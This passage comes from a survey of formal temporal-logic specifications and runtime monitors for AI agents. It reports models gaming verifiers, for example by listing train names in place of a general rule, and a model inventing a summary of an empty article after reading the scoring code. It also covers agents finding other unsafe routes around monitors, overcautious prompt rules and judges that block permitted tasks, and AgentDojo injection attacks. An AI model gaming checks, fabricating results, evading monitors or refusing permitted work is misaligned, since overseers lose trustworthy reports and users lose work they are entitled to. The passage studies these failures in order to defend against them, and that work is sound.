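Any advantage of formal specifications would come from their effect on the people writing them, so an experiment should assign authors to notations at random. One group would write ordinary rewards however they liked, another would write scalar outcome rewards with memory, and a third would write temporal formulas. All three would get the same task description, the same propositions and the same amount of time. Half of each group could also use the best available tools for testing their kind of objective, which would separate the effect of the notation from that of the tools.

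The tasks would have known gaps, as in Osei's gridworld, and a true score hidden from both the authors and the agents. They should include rewards an agent can collect in a loop, requests it can prevent, detectors it can fool and bugs in the simulator. Every agent should have the same learning algorithm, amount of training and demonstrations. Agents should be trained on each outcome reward and formula both with and without shaping that preserves its optimal policies, so that the effects of sparseness aren't mistaken for the effects of language.

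Failing to forbid an exploit leads the agent to use it only if the exploit also gives the agent an advantage under the objective. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* proves that a policy that always satisfies a formula remains optimal after the engineer weakens a clause. Retraining may therefore show no difference even when the clause matters. In the gridworld with the button, however, leaving out the clause changes the optimal policy.

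An agent would count as gaming if it did well on the written objective but badly on the true score, and as failing to learn if it did badly on both. The researchers should also repeat the training with stronger learning algorithms, which may find more loopholes.

The sample size depends on the number of authors, because repeated training on one author's objective gives no information about other authors. If 40% of scalar outcome rewards led to gaming and formulas halved that rate, the experiment would need about 80 authors in each of those two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If formulas and outcome rewards performed about equally well, and both did better than free-form rewards, the benefit would come from rewarding outcomes. If formulas did better than outcome rewards only with the testing tools, the benefit would come from checking,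 but if they did better even without the tools, it would come from the notation itself.

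## Formal specifications for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by writing text and calling tools, such as a database query, a payment function or a shell command. Each call has a name and arguments, and software between the model and its tools can log the call and its result. An engineer can check this log to see whether the agent issued a refund, whereas the office robot needed a camera and a classifier to tell whether it was holding coffee.

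### A rule over tool calls

For a language-model agent, the trace is a sequence of typed events. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) represents each call by its action, named arguments, whether it succeeded, and a short extract of its output. Propositions test these fields, and LTLf is suitable because sessions eventually end, so their traces are finite.

Take the rule "no refund is issued before identity is verified". Let *refund* be true when the agent calls the refund tool, and *verified* be true when a call to the identity-checking tool succeeds. The rule is

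(¬refund U verified) ∨ G ¬refund

The second half covers sessions without any refund. A plain "until" would count such a session as a violation if the agent never verified anyone's identity. This combination is called "weak until" and is written ¬refund W verified.

The monitor is an automaton with three states, "Unverified", "Verified" and "Violated". On a short log it works as follows:

| Call | State before | Verdict | State after |
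|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order of customer 17 | Unverified | allow | Unverified |
| Check the identity of customer 17 (fails) | Unverified | allow | Unverified |
| Refund customer 17 | Unverified | block | Unverified |
| Check the identity of customer 17 (succeeds) | Unverified | allow | Verified |
| Refund customer 17 | Verified | allow | Verified |

The blocked refund never runs, so the monitor leaves it out of the trace. If the monitor were instead applied to a finished log in which that refund had gone through, it would move to "Violated" and stay there, even though the later check succeeded.

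The definitions of the propositions matter as much as the formula. If *verified* tested only whether the agent had called the identity tool, the failed check in the second row would unlock the refund. If it ignored the customer's number, checking customer 17 would unlock a refund for customer 23. VIGIL's rules prevent this with a variable that must have the same value in both calls. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for a travel agent that has to check the distance before booking, so a check of the route from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

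Rules about what must happen later are harder to enforce. Under G(refund → F confirmation), every refund needs a confirmation message, but the agent can always send it later, so no single call breaks the rule. In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) handle this by reminding the agent of any unmet requirement when it tries to end the session, and recording a failure if the agent still doesn't meet it.

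### What the monitors measure

Xiao and colleagues write each requirement as a contract with two formulas, an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, the assumption might be that a policy service supplies valid refund limits, and the guarantee might be that the agent stays within them. If the service supplies invalid limits, the monitor reports a failed assumption, not a violation by the agent.

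The contracts were tested on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven domains, including banking and healthcare. The written procedure permits some of the tasks and forbids others. All four versions of the agent used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Version | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
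| Second language model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| Monitor | 90% | 98% |

The monitor therefore lowered task success by only one percentage point on average. The prompt lowered it by 27 points and the judge by 67, because both stopped the agent from doing things the procedure allowed. The monitor caused a larger drop in healthcare, from 90% to 83%, where the agent received a message explaining the block and could have tried again, but didn't.

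SOPBench suits the monitor well because it supplies its procedures as structured graphs of constraints, which avoids most of the difficulty of translating English into rules. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software the system builds on. When Xiao and colleagues applied the same rules to recorded runs of 23 models, the rules caught only about 75% of the unsafe runs. They attribute the misses to requirements that the rules didn't cover.

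Li and colleagues measured detection of rule violations rather than task success. VIGIL uses a language model to translate the documentation of an agent's tools into rules, and a logic solver then checks the log of each run against them. It caught 69 of the 72 runs that broke a documented rule and raised false alarms on 8 of 80 harmless runs. A language model that read each whole run caught 48 and raised 5 false alarms. VIGIL missed one violation because the log showed only a single call to a script, which wrote an archive and deleted the original file without checking the archive first. In one false alarm, the documentation restricted *bulk* changes to a calendar, but the translated rule left out "bulk" and so flagged a change to one appointment.

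MENTOR blocks calls and also advises the agent. It treats the rules as a game between the agent and its environment, as in reactive synthesis, and works out which calls would make a violation unavoidable and which would make progress. If an agent tries to book too early, MENTOR tells it which call has to come first. Anand and colleagues report that agents under other monitors often kept repeating the same blocked call.

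The evaluation measures the probability that an agent completes a task correctly on all five attempts. With MENTOR, this probability rose from 62% to 77% for GPT-5.4 mini on one set of tasks and from 21% to 40% on a set of retail tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 23% to 26% on the retail tasks, which is within the margin of error.

A count of violations can also mislead. Xiao and colleagues scored recorded runs of Claude 3.7, a model from early 2025, on customer-service tasks in three domains. The model reached the right outcome in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but there was no task where all four attempts were both correct and free of violations. Nearly all of its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks with four correct, violation-free attempts rose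 from zero to between 19% and 59%. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish this lapse from a more serious one, such as giving a refund to an impostor.

### Enforcing a rule and training on it

None of these three systems changes the model's weights, but while the agent is running, one version of MENTOR prevents the model from choosing words that would begin a forbidden call.

An advantage of enforcement is that the monitor's verdict doesn't depend on the model. When Xiao and colleagues switched to a weaker model, the monitor still stopped 98% of forbidden tasks, while rules in the prompt stopped only 45%, down from 94%. Even with the monitor, success on permitted tasks fell from 90% to 68% because the weaker model was less capable.

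Training would use the monitor's verdict as a reward. The automaton for the refund rule could become a reward machine that gives a reward of 1 at the end of every session without a violation. Xiao and colleagues have not yet converted their contracts into reward machines to train the model further, but they list this as future work.

A model trained this way might follow the rule even where no monitor is running, but nothing would guarantee it. Training would also bring back the problem of vacuous satisfaction, because an agent that refuses every refund never breaks the rule. A monitor also allows this behaviour, but a reward for compliance would encourage it. The reward would therefore also have to depend on whether the agent solved the customer's problem, which is much harder to determine from a log.

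The engineer would also have to decide whether to block calls during training. If the monitor blocks every unverified refund and the reward depends only on the calls that run, proposing unverified refunds doesn't lower the agent's reward. The agent may then keep proposing them after someone removes the monitor. A penalty for each blocked proposal would prevent this.

### Verified outputs as rewards

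Formal checks already serve as training rewards when the model's output is formal, as in *SpecRL*, where the model writes specifications for working programs. The verifier accepts even a trivial specification such as "ensures true", so the reward can't depend on verification alone.

The reward has four parts: 0.05 for output that contains a usable file, 0.15 if the file compiles, 0.30 if the verifier accepts it, and up to 0.50 for a specification that rules out wrong behaviour. The last part is 0.50 times the fraction of wrong outputs that the specification rejects. These wrong outputs are made by running the program and changing its output. For example, a program that returns the largest number in a list gives 5 for the input 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, and a changed output might be 100. A specification that requires only "at least as large as every element" accepts 100, so it is too weak.

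*SpecRL* gives vacuous specifications a reward of zero. Otherwise, "ensures true" would earn 0.50 for passing the first three stages, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would earn 0.20. The paper doesn't report a training run without this precaution, so it doesn't show that models would learn to write vacuous specifications.

The paper tested the two main parts of the reward separately on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without the reward for verification, the model's specifications rejected more wrong outputs (29% against 22%) but passed the verifier less often than before reinforcement learning. Without the reward for rejecting wrong outputs, the specifications became weaker. Even the largest trained model, with 7 billion parameters, wrote specifications that rejected only 24% of the wrong outputs on the main test, up from 18%, and passed the verifier on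 10% of attempts. The reward also compares the specification only with the program, so a specification that accurately describes a buggy program's behavior receives the full reward.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) studies a reasoning task in which models exploited the verifier. The model sees descriptions of trains, some eastbound and some westbound, and has to find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier checks whether the rule gives the right direction for every train shown. Some models listed the eastbound trains by name, which passes the check without any general rule.

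To detect this, the researchers renamed the trains and checked whether the same answer still worked. A rule about red cars does, but a list of names doesn't. GPT-5 nano, a small model from 2025, listed names on 368 of 1,000 tasks, and the full GPT-5 did so on 4. Older models not trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable answers never did. Two of the three OLMo-3 models that had this training never did either, so it doesn't always produce the shortcut.

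A controlled experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of one model, using the original check as the reward for one and the check with renamed trains for the other. In the first copy, a gap between the two scores opened about halfway through training and reached about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second it stayed near zero. The original check made no errors on the trains it used, but it failed because giving the right label for those trains is a weaker requirement than stating a general rule. The experiment covers one kind of puzzle and one fairly small model.

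### Two requirements that resist formalisation

"Stay within the authorised scope" is partly a rule about events. An engineer can list the tools the agent may call, the folders it may write to, the people it may email and the amount it may spend. Xiao and colleagues' vocabulary already includes propositions for permissions, file paths and running totals, so G(write → in_project_folder) requires no judgement.

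But someone has to decide what belongs on the lists. Xiao and colleagues tested their rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides malicious instructions in emails and search results. The rules reduced the share of successful attacks in recorded runs from 18.0% to 5.3%, but the researchers defined the legitimate targets using the benchmark's record of what each task was supposed to change. A real user who writes "tidy up my project folder" supplies no such record. If the agent deletes last year's drafts, it makes a permitted call on a permitted folder, but whether the user authorised the deletion depends on what they meant by "tidy up".

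Less of the task "Write a useful report" can be specified formally, but an engineer can require that the file exists, that it has fewer than 2,000 words, and that the agent opened each document before citing it. The last requirement is a precedence rule like the one for refunds, with the document's name as the shared variable.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes several failures, one of which such a rule would have caught. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to summarise several articles, but the file for one of them was empty. After reading the scoring code, which checked only the format, it made up a summary of the missing article. A rule that the agent must first read some text from the article would reject this run. It would still accept a run in which the agent read a real article and summarised it wrongly, or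 summarised it correctly for a reader who needed something else.

The engineer could ask a second language model to judge whether the report is useful and treat its answer as a proposition. The specification F useful is then formal, but the judge is now the labelling function, and it can be wrong, like the office robot's faulty detectors. An agent can keep submitting bad drafts until the judge wrongly accepts one, or learn during training what kind of bad report the judge accepts.

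Narrower questions reduce this problem. MENTOR also uses a language model to label tool outputs, but the model only chooses from a short list of labels, such as whether a stated distance is under 500 km. A person can check an answer about distance in seconds, and careful readers are less likely to disagree about it than about whether a report is useful. Anand and colleagues still found that the open-weight models they tried struggled with this labeling unless trained for it.

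### The optimistic and the sceptical position

Optimists can point out that an agent's most damaging actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders, usually go through tools. The log often has exact labels for these actions, which robots rarely have. A malicious email also can't change the rule that a monitor checks. And once someone fixes a fault in a formal check, the fix applies to every later run, as it did with the renamed trains.

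Sceptics reply that agents find ways around the rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes one in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, however, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This looks very different from the one-point loss on SOPBench, though Dantas and colleagues caution that the finding comes from a single study and needs replication. Training may also make agents more inclined to look for such routes. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its instructions more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%.

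Much of this disagreement depends on how general the agent's tools are. If a rule forbids an agent from refunding unverified customers, it might give them store credit of the same value instead. If the agent has only ten tools, an engineer can find every one that moves money and extend the rule to all of them. If it has a shell, it can write a program that does almost anything, so no one can list all the dangerous calls in advance.

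Li and colleagues also tested the same 152 runs with Progent, a system that instead permits only calls matching an approved list. It raised false alarms on 47 of the 80 harmless runs and missed 32 of the 72 violations.
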